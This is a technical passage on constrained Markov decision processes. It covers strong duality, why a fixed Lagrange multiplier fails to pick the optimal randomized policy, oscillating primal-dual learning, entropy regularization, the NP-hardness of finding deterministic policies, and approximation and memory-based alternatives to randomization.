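A fixed penalty can also fail to produce the best deterministic policy. With a budget of 1.8, that policy takes the risk in $s_1$ and $s_3$ but not in $s_2$. The risk in $s_3$ is worth taking only if $\lambda$ is at most 1. For any such $\lambda$, the risk in $s_2$ has a penalized reward of at least 3, so the agent takes that risk too.

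### The right value without the right policy

To see why the multiplier still gives the optimal reward, let

$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi \big[V_0(\pi) - \lambda\,(V_1(\pi) - d)\big].$$

A policy within the budget has $V_1(\pi) \le d$, so the expression in brackets is at least its reward. $D(\lambda)$ is therefore an upper bound on the optimal reward for every $\lambda \ge 0$. In the three-start example, the bound is 4.5 at $\lambda = 1$, 4 at $\lambda = 2$ and 4.5 at $\lambda = 3$. Its minimum, 4, equals the optimal reward. This equality, known as strong duality, holds for every feasible discounted CMDP with finitely many states and actions, because such a problem can be written as a linear program.

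The tie is just as general. Let $\lambda^*$ minimize $D$, and let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy. By strong duality, $\pi^*$ attains the maximum in $D(\lambda^*)$. It has the same occupancy measure as some mixture of deterministic policies, so its penalized reward is a weighted average of theirs. No policy's penalized reward can exceed the maximum, and this average equals it, so every deterministic policy in the mixture attains the maximum too. If no deterministic policy is optimal under the budget, each of these policies ties with $\pi^*$ but either exceeds the budget or earns less reward.

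*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier is enough, and compares it to a mistake in rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy has an expected gain of zero against an opponent who chooses uniformly at random, but only the uniform strategy leaves the opponent no reason to change. In a CMDP, we can imagine an opponent who sets $\lambda$ to minimize the expression in brackets. If the agent always takes the risk in $s_2$, it exceeds the budget by 0.5 and the opponent gains by raising $\lambda$. If it never does, it stays 0.5 below the budget and the opponent gains by lowering $\lambda$. Changing $\lambda$ makes no difference only when $q_2 = 1/2$.

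With one constraint and a known model, the missing step is easy. We find two tied deterministic policies, one on each side of the budget, and compute the weights that bring their average cost to 1.5. This is harder with many constraints and many ties. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) notes that recovering a policy from the multipliers is generally no easier than solving the original problem.

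In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) extend strong duality to long-run averages over randomized stationary policies, but their result has the same limitation. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. Suppose an agent earns 2 per step at a cost of 1 while it stays in room A, and 1 per step at no cost while it stays in room B. Moving between the rooms takes a step without reward or cost, and the budget is 0.5 per step. Within this budget, the agent can get as close as it likes to an average reward of 1.5 by moving very rarely, but no randomized stationary policy reaches 1.5. The right multiplier is 1, which makes both rooms worth 1 per step after the penalty. Never moving therefore maximizes the penalized reward, but an agent that starts in A and stays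 there incurs a cost of 1 per step, twice its budget.

### What a single reward can express

Using a different reward function does not help. For any reward function, if a randomized policy maximizes the expected total reward, some deterministic policy does too, as the first section showed. So a problem in which every optimal policy randomizes can't be equivalent to maximizing a single reward function on the same states and actions.

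Szepesvári uses this argument to criticize Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, according to which we can think of all goals as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. He concludes that the hypothesis is limiting for problems with budgets. He still defends a weaker reading, that research should concentrate on problems with one reward, partly because methods for CMDPs can reuse solutions to such problems.

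The objection applies only where the agent has to randomize. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a simple reward can produce any deterministic policy by giving $+1$ for the action the policy prescribes and $-1$ for every other action. No such reward exists for a policy that takes the risk in $s_2$ half the time, because a reward can at best make that policy tie with others.

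People disagree partly because they have different goals in mind. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) responds to an article by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. This is true, and a penalized reward is such a combination, but no weight replaces the budget in the three-start example. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a single reward to express a task with several objectives, and find that it can't express most such tasks.

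*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) specifies the conditions a goal must satisfy for the hypothesis to hold. These build on the axioms of expected utility theory, including independence, which implies that a lottery between two options is never better than both. A goal with a budget on average cost violates independence. Always taking the risk in both $s_1$ and $s_2$ exceeds the budget, and taking it only in $s_1$ earns 3, but a fair lottery between these two policies stays within the budget and earns 4. Someone who regards independence as a requirement of rationality can therefore object to the goal itself, but that does not help an operator who faces a legal limit on average emissions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the hypothesis also rules out incommensurable goals, and recommends being open to other ways of describing what an agent should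 do.

Another way around the impossibility is to enlarge the state, since the result holds only for the original states and actions. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) make the multiplier $\lambda$ part of the state. The agent learns how to act for every value of $\lambda$, which keeps changing while the agent acts. In the three-start example, the agent could take the risk in $s_2$ whenever $\lambda$ is below 2. After each episode, $\lambda$ would rise a little if the episode cost more than 1.5 and fall a little if it cost less. When $\lambda$ is below 2, the expected cost is 2, so $\lambda$ tends to rise. When it is above 2, the expected cost is 1, so it tends to fall. The multiplier therefore stays near 2, and the agent takes the risk in about half of its visits to $s_2$ without randomizing.

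*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) uses a single reward on an enlarged state. The state includes a running balance $z$ of the constraint, and when the balance changes from $z$ to $z'$, the agent receives an extra reward of $\Phi(z) - \Phi(z')$ for some function $\Phi$. Over a run, the intermediate values of $\Phi$ cancel, so the sum of these extra rewards depends only on the initial and final balance.

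Both constructions avoid the objection by changing the problem. The agent keeps to its budget over a long sequence of decisions, and each decision depends on what it spent before. The additional state variable is also continuous, which Grontas and colleagues warn makes methods that store a value for every state practically unusable.

### Learning that swings between policies

Many learning algorithms adjust the multiplier while they learn the policy. In each round, a primal-dual method improves the policy for the current penalized reward and then updates the multiplier by

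$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(V_1(\pi) - d)\},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Costs above the budget raise $\lambda$, and costs below it lower $\lambda$.

In the three-start example, suppose the agent fully solves the penalized problem in each round, the step size $\eta$ is 0.1, and $\lambda$ starts at 1.97. The agent takes the risk in $s_1$ and $s_2$, which costs 2, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.05 to 2.02. It then takes the risk only in $s_1$, which costs 1, so $\lambda$ falls back to 1.97. The agent alternates between these two deterministic policies forever, and neither is optimal. A smaller step size keeps $\lambda$ closer to 2 but doesn't stop the agent from alternating.

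Smaller policy updates need not help either. Szepesvári simulates a problem with one state and two actions, where $x$ is the probability of the first action. The aim is to minimize $x$ subject to $x \ge 1/2$. The solution is $x = 1/2$ with a multiplier of 1, and the gradient updates are

$$x \leftarrow x - a\,(1-\lambda), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + b\,\big(\tfrac12 - x\big),$$

with $x$ kept between 0 and 1. If both step sizes equal a constant $\eta$ and both updates use the old values, the squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ in each round, until $x$ or $\lambda$ reaches a limit. The updates circle around the solution and drift outward.

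In the simulation, the step sizes shrink at different rates, and only the variable with the smaller steps converges. With $a = 1/k$ and $b = 1/\sqrt{k}$ in round $k$, the multiplier adapts faster than the policy. It responds to small deviations of $x$ from 1/2 and pushes $x$ back, so $x$ settles at 1/2 after some oscillation. With the two step sizes exchanged, $\lambda$ converges to 1 but $x$ keeps swinging between 0 and 1, because the policy has time to optimize fully for the current $\lambda$, and this drives $x$ to 0 or 1 unless $\lambda$ is exactly 1.

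Szepesvári observes that nearly all papers on learning in CMDPs that use two such rates let the policy adapt faster. One possible reason is that this allows them to reuse existing algorithms for ordinary MDPs. His evidence for the opposite choice is one simulation without noise. The theorem that motivates that choice does not strictly apply to this problem, and he lists a proof of convergence as an open question.

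### Averaging over rounds

The swings cancel on average. The update rule implies that after $T$ rounds with policies $\pi_0,\dots,\pi_{T-1}$,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} V_1(\pi_t) - d \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_T - \lambda_0}{\eta\,T}.$$

If the multiplier stays bounded, the average excess over the budget therefore falls to zero or below. In the three-start example, the policies alternate between one with cost 2 and reward 5 and one with cost 1 and reward 3. Their average cost is 1.5 and their average reward is 4, which matches the optimum. Many guarantees for primal-dual methods concern this average.

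An agent that relies on such a guarantee has to use a mixture of the $T$ policies, drawing one at random before it starts. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that the agent must store every policy from training and that the mixture stays within the budget only on average over the draw. In the example, every run with an optimal mixture follows a policy that costs either 2 or 1.

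We can avoid the initial draw by averaging the occupancy measures and converting the result into one randomized stationary policy, but occupancy measures are hard to compute in large problems. Averaging action probabilities is easier but can give a different expected cost, as in the stay-or-leave example. Grontas and colleagues point out that averaging the parameters of neural network policies doesn't work either.

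The algorithm in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) does not update multipliers. It uses samples to identify an optimal corner of the linear program, that is, which state-action pairs have positive entries and which budgets are active. It then fixes these choices, solves the program repeatedly while adjusting the budgets to what remains, and averages the solutions. The number of samples grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$ for an error of $\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. This rate depends on a gap between the best corner and the others, and on a simulator that can sample any state-action pair.

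### Why entropy removes the tie

A small bonus for randomness makes the best policy unique. The entropy of a distribution measures how random it is. With two actions, one of which has probability $q$, the entropy is $h(q) = -q\ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$, which is 0 if the agent always takes the same action and largest at $q = 1/2$. In the three-start example with weight $\tau > 0$ on entropy, the agent maximizes $q\,(r-\lambda c) + \tau h(q)$ in each state, where $r$ and $c$ belong to the risky action. The unique solution is

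$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-\lambda c)/\tau}}.$$

At a tie, $r-\lambda c$ is 0 and the agent takes each action half the time. Otherwise it takes the better action more often, but not always. The following table lists several values of $\tau$, the multiplier at which the policy uses exactly the budget of 1.5, and the resulting policy.

| $\tau$ | Multiplier | Risk in $s_1$ | Risk in $s_2$ | Risk in $s_3$ | Expected reward |
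|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 2.03 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 3.87 |
| 0.5 | 2.01 | 0.997 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 3.99 |
| no bonus | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |

With an entropy bonus added to the objective, the right multiplier determines the policy, but that policy randomizes in every state and earns slightly less reward than the optimal constrained policy. The bound of one randomization per active constraint no longer applies, because the bonus makes the objective nonlinear in the occupancy measure.

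The same holds in longer problems. Entropy is strictly concave, so the average of two different distributions has more entropy than the average of their entropies. Two different action distributions in a state therefore can't both be best. The best policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the action's penalized value including later bonuses, so every action has a positive probability. If the agent moves a small probability $\delta$ to an action it never takes, it loses an amount proportional to $\delta$ but gains about $\tau\delta\ln(1/\delta)$ from the entropy bonus, which is larger when $\delta$ is small enough.

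A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a policy's action probabilities are from those of a reference policy, has a similar effect. The best policy's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, so the agent randomizes in every state where the reference policy does, and over the same actions. If the reference policy chooses uniformly among the same number of actions in every state, the KL penalty is equivalent to the entropy bonus up to a constant.

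Neither term makes the reward hypothesis hold, because both depend on the policy's probabilities and not only on the state and the action taken. They do help with learning. Without the bonus, the cost in the three-start example jumps from 2 to 1 at $\lambda = 2$. With $\tau = 1$, it falls smoothly from 1.63 at $\lambda = 1.9$ to 1.43 at $\lambda = 2.1$, so small changes in the multiplier no longer change the cost much. The smaller the bonus, the more accurate the multiplier has to be. With $\tau = 0.01$, raising the multiplier from 2 to 2.01 lowers the probability of taking the risk in $s_2$ from 0.5 to 0.05.

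### Guarantees for the final policy

Recent work uses such terms to prove last-iterate convergence, where the last policy in training is itself nearly optimal and nearly within budget. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023) proved what they believe to be the first such result with an explicit rate for methods that update the policy and the multiplier together. One of their methods adds an entropy bonus for the policy and a quadratic term for the multiplier. The other adds neither and uses optimistic gradient steps, which extrapolate from recent gradients. This second method's error shrinks by a constant factor per round, but Lu and colleagues note that the factor depends on constants that may be unbounded.

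Lu and colleagues also criticize and drop the assumption, common in this literature, that an episode can start in every state. They still assume that some policy stays strictly below every budget and, in their main results, that the algorithm can compute policy values exactly. If their algorithm solves the entropy-regularized problem almost completely before each multiplier update, it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ policy updates for an error of $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. With a single policy update per multiplier update, the bound is $1/\varepsilon^5$, or $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$ if the first policy is already close to the best one for the initial multiplier. Finally, the algorithm fixes the multiplier and solves one more penalized problem, which works only because the entropy bonus removes the tie.

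Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, study an agent that doesn't know the model and has to explore. They also assume that some policy stays strictly within the budgets, and that transitions and rewards are linear in known features or belong to suitable function classes. For small state spaces, their bound on the number of episodes grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^{14}$ in earlier work. It also grows with the sixteenth power of the episode length, so it is of little use for estimating how many episodes a practical problem would need. In a small synthetic problem, their regularized method oscillated much less than the same method without regularization.

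If the model is known and finite, the final policy can converge without a permanent change to the objective. The algorithm of Grontas and colleagues repeatedly solves an MDP with a quadratic penalty for moving away from a reference point, then projects onto the set of occupancy measures that satisfy the constraints. The penalty makes each solution unique, so there is no tie to break. But the reference point moves each round, and the algorithm converges to a solution of the original problem, not of a regularized one.

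## Insisting on a deterministic policy

Even if an algorithm finds the right probabilities, an operator may not want to deploy a policy that chooses actions at random. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the example of a website that randomly chooses what each customer sees, which would raise questions about accountability, reproducibility and explainability. An operator who insists on a deterministic policy usually gives up some reward and faces a much harder computation. In some problems, however, time, memory or a finely varying state can replace randomization.

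### One budget and many indivisible choices

The three-start example has only eight deterministic policies, so we could list them all. With 100 start states there would be $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, and no known method finds the best one quickly in every case.

Finding the best deterministic policy for a CMDP is NP-hard, even with one constraint and one decision per episode, because every knapsack problem with indivisible goods can be written as a problem of this kind. Suppose a buyer has $W$ to spend on $n$ goods with prices $w_i$ and values $v_i$. We can build a CMDP with $n$ equally likely start states, one for each good, in which the agent either buys the good or declines, and the episode then ends. Buying in state $i$ has a reward of $n v_i$ and a cost of $n w_i$, while declining has neither. Since each state occurs with probability $1/n$, the expected reward of a deterministic policy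 is the total value of the goods it buys, and its expected cost is their total price. With a budget of $W$, the best deterministic policy therefore buys the goods that solve the knapsack problem.

The hard cases involve numbers with many digits. If all prices are whole numbers and the buyer has 10,000 to spend, a table can record the highest value achievable for each total price up to 10,000. Updating the table once for each of 100 goods takes about a million steps. Approximation methods round the numbers so that a smaller table is enough.

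With one constraint, finding a feasible deterministic policy is at least easy. The agent can ignore the reward and minimize the cost, which means solving an ordinary MDP. If the resulting policy exceeds the budget, so does every other policy. This method no longer works with two constraints, and *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) notes that finding any feasible deterministic policy is then NP-hard.

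Suppose a buyer must spend exactly 10 on goods priced at 3, 5, 8 and 9. We can express this as two budget constraints, one requiring spending of at most 10 and the other at least 10. No selection of these goods costs 10, so no deterministic policy is feasible. In general, deciding whether such a selection exists is NP-hard. A randomized policy is easy to find, because buying each good with probability 0.4 spends $0.4 \cdot 25 = 10$ on average.

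### A tour through every state

The knapsack argument uses many start states and a single decision in each. *Constrained discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (Feinberg, 2000) proves NP-hardness using one start state and no randomness in the environment. A Hamiltonian cycle is a round trip along the edges of a graph that visits every vertex exactly once. Deciding whether a graph has one is a classic NP-hard problem, and Feinberg showed that it is a special case of finding an optimal deterministic policy under constraints.

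Szepesvári gives a simple form of the reduction, which starts from a directed graph with $N$ vertices. Each vertex is a state, and each edge leaving it is an action that moves the agent along that edge with certainty. The agent starts in a state $s_0$ and receives a reward of 1 whenever it leaves $s_0$. All other actions give zero reward.

A deterministic policy chooses one outgoing edge for each vertex, so it fixes the agent's whole route. If the agent first returns to $s_0$ after $m$ steps, it returns every $m$ steps and earns

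$$1 + \gamma^m + \gamma^{2m} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^m}.$$

If the agent never returns to its starting vertex, it earns 1. If it does return, it can't visit any vertex twice on the way, because it would then repeat the same loop forever. So $m$, the number of steps it takes to return, is at most $N$, and it equals $N$ only if the route is a Hamiltonian cycle. A deterministic policy therefore earns exactly $1/(1-\gamma^N)$ if and only if it follows a Hamiltonian cycle. If one constraint requires at least this amount and another allows at most this amount, finding a feasible deterministic policy is equivalent to finding a Hamiltonian cycle.

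A single constraint is enough if the reward is also the objective. Round trips shorter than $N$ steps earn more than $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, and never returning earns less. If we maximize the reward subject to an upper limit of $1/(1-\gamma^N)$, the best deterministic policy reaches the limit if and only if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

Suppose a map has four places (home, a crossroads and two villages), with roads only between the crossroads and each of the other three. It has no Hamiltonian cycle, because any tour of all four places passes the crossroads more than once. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the target is $1/(1-1/16) = 16/15$. A deterministic policy that goes home from the crossroads returns every two steps and earns $4/3$. One that goes to a village never gets home and earns 1. Neither value equals the target.

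A randomized stationary policy can. Let $p$ be the probability of going home from the crossroads, and let $V$ and $H$ be the expected discounted rewards from home and from the crossroads. Then

$$V = 1 + \tfrac12 H, \qquad H = \tfrac12\,pV + \tfrac14\,(1-p)H,$$

which gives $V = 1 + p/3$. With $p = 1/5$ the agent earns exactly $16/15$. The linear program finds this policy without any search for a tour, because it needs only the flow equations and two more linear constraints. Dolgov and Durfee (2006), in *Resource Allocation Among Agents with MDP-Induced Preferences*, point out that such programs can be solved in polynomial time.

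An agent with memory can meet the target without randomizing. It goes from home to the crossroads, then to a village, and back through the crossroads to home. It returns every four steps and earns $16/15$, but it has to remember whether it has already been to the village. The Hamiltonian reduction therefore applies only to policies that fix one action per state. The knapsack reduction applies with or without memory, because its agent makes only one decision.

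### Searching for the exact optimum

We can still write the search for the best deterministic policy as an optimization program by adding yes-or-no variables to the linear program. For each state-action pair, let $z(s,a)$ be 1 if the policy may use the action and 0 otherwise, and require

$$\sum_a z(s,a) \le 1, \qquad x(s,a) \le \frac{z(s,a)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first condition allows one action per state. The second forces $x(s,a)$ to zero for every other action. It does not restrict the chosen action, because no entry of an occupancy measure exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs*, a 2005 paper by the same two researchers, uses a similar reduction to mixed integer programming and also covers problems with several discount factors.

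Solvers for mixed integer programs can take exponential time in the worst case but are often much faster. Dolgov and Durfee (2006) use such a program to allocate shared equipment among agents that each face an MDP. They solve problems in minutes that would require a straightforward method to consider up to $2^{100}$ bundles of equipment. Their constraints differ from budgets on expected cost, so this result only suggests that NP-hardness need not rule out exact solutions in practice.

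### An approximation that keeps the budget

*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, also by McMahan, gives an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal deterministic policy that stays within the budget. The method assumes a fixed number $H$ of steps, though McMahan notes that it extends to discounted problems.

Because all branches share one budget, the agent can't solve the original problem by working backwards from the last step. McMahan therefore exchanges the roles of reward and cost. The agent has to earn at least a given amount, which he calls a value demand, and minimizes its cost. It keeps the current demand $v$ as part of its state. In state $s$ with demand $v$, it chooses an action $a$ and also a demand $v_{s'}$ for every possible next state $s'$, such that

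$$r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,v_{s'} \ge v.$$

If the process moves to $s'$, the agent continues with the demand $v_{s'}$. Because the demands fix in advance how much each branch has to contribute, the agent can minimize the cost in each branch separately. The problem is then an ordinary MDP on a larger state space.

In the three-start example, we can treat drawing the start state as the first step. The following table gives the lowest-cost deterministic policy for each demand.

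| Expected reward demanded | Takes the risk in | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no state | 0 |
| above 0, up to 0.67 | $s_3$ | 0.67 |
| above 0.67, up to 3 | $s_1$ | 1 |
| above 3, up to 3.67 | $s_1$ and $s_3$ | 1.67 |
| above 3.67, up to 5 | $s_1$ and $s_2$ | 2 |
| above 5, up to 5.67 | all three | 2.67 |

The highest demand that a budget of 1.5 allows is 3. The agent meets it by demanding 9 in $s_1$ and nothing in the other two states.

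Choosing the demands for the next states is again a knapsack problem. With 100 next states and two possible demands for each, there are $2^{100}$ combinations. McMahan's algorithm processes the next states one at a time, tracking the expected reward promised so far. In the example, the promised total is 0 or 3 after $s_1$, and 0, 2, 3 or 5 after $s_2$. The number of totals could double with every state, so the algorithm rounds each total down to a multiple of a small number $\delta$. With $\delta = 1$, the totals in the example could only be whole numbers from 0 to 5, and with more states their number would depend only on the range of rewards. For each total, the algorithm keeps the lowest-cost way to reach it. It also rounds the demands themselves, which limits the size of the enlarged state space.

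Rounding down could make a demand seem unmet when it is in fact met. The algorithm therefore lowers the demand slightly, by enough to cover the rounding error, so that it never discards a policy that truly meets it. As a result, the policy it finds costs no more than the best deterministic policy and stays within the budget. Only the reward can suffer. The errors add up over time steps and over next states, so with $S$ states McMahan sets

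$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{H(S+1)+1},$$

which keeps the total loss of reward below $\varepsilon$. If no deterministic policy is feasible, the algorithm reports this correctly.

With $A$ actions and rewards no larger than $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, the running time is of order

$$\frac{H^7 S^5 A\, r_{\max}^3}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

This bound is polynomial if $r_{\max}$ is not too large. For nonnegative rewards, a second version of the algorithm rounds to powers instead of multiples and guarantees a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the optimal reward. Its running time depends only on the logarithm of $r_{\max}$. McMahan shows that some such assumption about rewards is unavoidable. The bounds are far too large to be a practical guide. With 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions, rewards up to 1 and an error of 0.1, the first bound is $5\cdot10^{20}$. McMahan describes a way to speed up the algorithm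 and leaves open whether a fundamentally faster one exists.

The method covers limits on the expected cost and limits that must hold in every run. It does not cover problems with chance constraints, which limit the probability that a run exceeds its budget, or problems with more than one constraint. For those problems, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find even a feasible deterministic policy unless P = NP, which would mean that problems such as the knapsack problem can be solved efficiently.

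### The role of memory in the approximation

McMahan's policies are deterministic but may depend on the full history. The current demand serves as the agent's memory, so the agent may take different actions in the same state at the same time step if it arrived there by different routes.

The guarantee depends on this freedom. A similar guarantee for policies that fix one action per state would imply an efficient method for finding Hamiltonian cycles. In the version of the Hamiltonian problem with one constraint, a discount factor of $1-1/N$ puts the upper limit on the reward at about 1.57 for a graph with 50 vertices. If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a deterministic stationary policy that follows it earns this amount. Every other deterministic stationary policy either exceeds the limit or never returns to the starting vertex and earns 1. An algorithm that stayed within the limit and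 came within 0.5 of the best reward would have to find the cycle. The gap between 1 and the limit stays above 0.5 in larger graphs, so allowing an error of 0.5 doesn't make the problem easier.

With memory, the agent can take a walk that visits some vertices repeatedly and others not at all, as long as it first returns home after exactly $N$ steps. Such a walk is easy to find by working out, step by step, which vertices the agent can reach without passing through home. Requiring a fixed action for each state therefore makes the problem harder than only ruling out randomization.

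### Allowing a small excess

McMahan handles several constraints in his 2025 paper by relaxing the budgets instead of the reward. The resulting deterministic policy earns at least as much as the best feasible one, but may exceed each budget by up to $\varepsilon$. Here the agent carries an artificial budget $b$ in its state instead of a value demand. For an expected cost, it chooses an action and a budget $b_{s'}$ for each next state such that

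$$c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,b_{s'} \le b.$$

The algorithm again goes through the next states one by one and rounds the partial sums, this time the costs.

In the example where a buyer has to spend exactly 10, a tolerance of 1 makes the problem solvable. The buyer can now buy either the good that costs 9 alone or the goods that cost 3 and 8 together.

The paper gives the first polynomial-time approximations for deterministic policies under several expected-cost constraints and for policies under chance constraints. The algorithm also handles a constant number of constraints of different kinds. McMahan's example is a car that must never run out of fuel, must keep its average CO₂ emissions within a limit and must keep the probability of excessive wear low. For continuous state spaces, a version of the algorithm may fall short of the optimal reward as well as exceed the constraint limits.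 McMahan proves matching lower bounds, so no efficient algorithm can offer a better type of guarantee for the general problem unless P = NP.

A small excess may be unacceptable if the budget is a legal limit. The operator can lower every budget by $\varepsilon$ before running the algorithm to keep the result within the original budgets. But the algorithm then compares its reward only with policies that satisfy the lower budgets, and there may be no such policy. In the example with the four goods, the two constraints would contradict each other.

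### Taking turns instead of tossing a coin

If the budget applies to a long-run average, an agent with memory doesn't need to randomize. Ross proved in *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* that, for problems with one constraint, a round-robin policy is optimal, which is deterministic but changes its behaviour over time.

An agent can avoid randomizing by taking actions in a fixed order. Suppose the machine that runs fast or slowly has a budget of 0.4 per step, where a fast step costs 1 and a slow one costs nothing. The agent could run it fast with probability 0.4 at each step, or run it fast on the first two of every five steps. Both policies have the same long-run average cost, but the fixed order makes the cost more predictable. After 1,000 steps, its average cost is exactly 0.4, while that of the randomized policy has a standard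 deviation of about 0.015.

The same principle works if the agent visits the relevant state at irregular times. With one constraint, some optimal policy randomizes in only one state $y$. If the agent keeps returning to $y$, we can split the run into stretches from one visit to the next. The expected length, reward and cost of a stretch depend only on the action at its beginning. If the coin selects an action with probability 0.4, then 40% of stretches begin with that action in the long run. Taking it on two of every five visits gives the same share, and therefore the same average reward and cost per step. If the required probability is irrational, the agent can take the action whenever its share of the visits so far is below that probability.

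Ross also considered steering policies, which depend on the entire past. A simple version would track the average cost so far and choose the higher-cost action in $y$ only when that average is below the budget. Ross conjectured that a steering policy is also optimal, and noted that it needs hardly more storage than a deterministic policy. In the simple version, the agent stores only the average and the number of steps.

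In a discounted problem, a fixed schedule can also replace randomization, but only if the discount factor is close enough to 1. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.99 and a budget of 50, the optimal policy ran the machine fast for 68 steps and then tossed a coin. A deterministic policy can instead run it fast for 68 steps, slowly for four, fast for one and slowly from then on. This brings the cost to only 0.004 below the budget, and adding fast steps much later can use up the remainder.

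For this machine, the agent can match every budget exactly if the discount factor is at least 1/2. It can skip any fast step that would exceed the budget, because the later steps together weigh at least as much as the skipped one. With a discount factor of 0.4, the later steps together weigh less. A fast first step costs 1, but running fast at every later step costs only 0.67 in total. If the budget is 0.8, a deterministic schedule can't use more than 0.67 of it.

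In the three-start example, a run contains only one decision, so memory within the run doesn't help. An agent that remembers earlier runs can take the risk every second time it is in $s_2$. Its average cost over many runs then approaches 1.5, although the expected cost of any one run, given the earlier ones, may be 1 or 2.

### Dividing a continuous state into regions

A state that varies continuously can also replace the coin, even if the agent has no memory. In the three-start example, the exact starting time of an episode replaced the coin, although it affected nothing else.

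A quantity that affects the reward can do the same. Suppose the agent also sees a sensor reading $z$ that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the risky action in $s_2$ has a reward of $5 + 2z$, which averages 6 as before. If the agent takes the risk when $z$ is between 1/4 and 3/4, it does so half the time, for an average reward of 6. Its expected reward is then 4 and its expected cost 1.5, as with the coin. The optimal policy instead takes the risk when $z$ is above 1/2, because the reward increases with $z$. This raises the average reward of these risks to 6.5 and the total expected reward to 4.08, at the same expected cost.

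In *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) prove that such regions exist in general. They assume that the fixed initial distribution and all transition probabilities are atomless, so no single state ever has positive probability. They also assume that the agent evaluates policies by a finite list of expected discounted totals, with bounded rewards and costs at each step. Then for every policy, including those that use history and randomize, some deterministic stationary policy has exactly the same totals. This is stronger than the result on optimal policies mentioned earlier, because it applies to every policy.

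The theorem also covers undiscounted processes that are uniformly absorbing. Such a process eventually reaches a set of states that it never leaves and where no further rewards or costs arise. The expected number of steps before this happens must be finite, and the part of it that lies beyond step $n$ must shrink to zero at a common rate for all policies:

$$\sup_\pi \sum_{t=n}^{\infty} \mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{still running at step } t) \;\to\; 0 \quad\text{as } n \to \infty.$$

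If we read $\gamma$ as the probability of surviving each step, the sum is $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy, so discounted problems satisfy the condition.

In October 2025, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau extended the theorem from Borel state spaces, which include all the usual continuous ones, to general measurable state spaces. One of their two proofs uses the corners of the set of occupancy measures that have given totals. In an atomless model, these corners are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic stationary policies with those totals, whereas a corner in a finite model allows as many randomizations as there are active constraints. The difference arises because, if an agent randomizes over a region of states in an atomless model, we can divide the region into more parts than there are totals and change the probabilities in several parts at once so that the effects on the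 totals cancel. The reverse changes also leave the totals unchanged, so the policy lies halfway between two others and can't be a corner.

The condition on transitions excludes many simple models. Suppose delivery robots start at random points in a city and all drive to one depot, where each takes a fast or slow route. The distribution of starting points is atomless, but every robot reaches the same state with certainty, so a policy that depends only on the current state may need to randomize at the depot. A policy that also remembers the starting point can avoid this by sending robots from the northern half of the city on the fast route and those from the southern half on the slow one.

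Digital sensors also have finitely many readings, so the theorem never applies exactly to them. But if each reading is rare, the action chosen for any one reading hardly affects the expected reward, so the loss from using only deterministic policies is small.

If the model has atoms, the agent may still have to randomize, but only once, before the start. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, show that in a uniformly absorbing model, a mixture of at most $d+1$ deterministic stationary policies can match any $d$ expected totals of any policy. Their October paper had shown this only for policies that randomize among $d+1$ deterministic rules at every visit.

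### Budgets that apply again after every observation

Randomizing helps when a constraint applies to an average, because the agent can exceed the limit after some coin flips if it stays far enough below it after others. If the agent has to meet the constraint again after each observation, it can't offset one outcome against another, and deterministic policies are enough.

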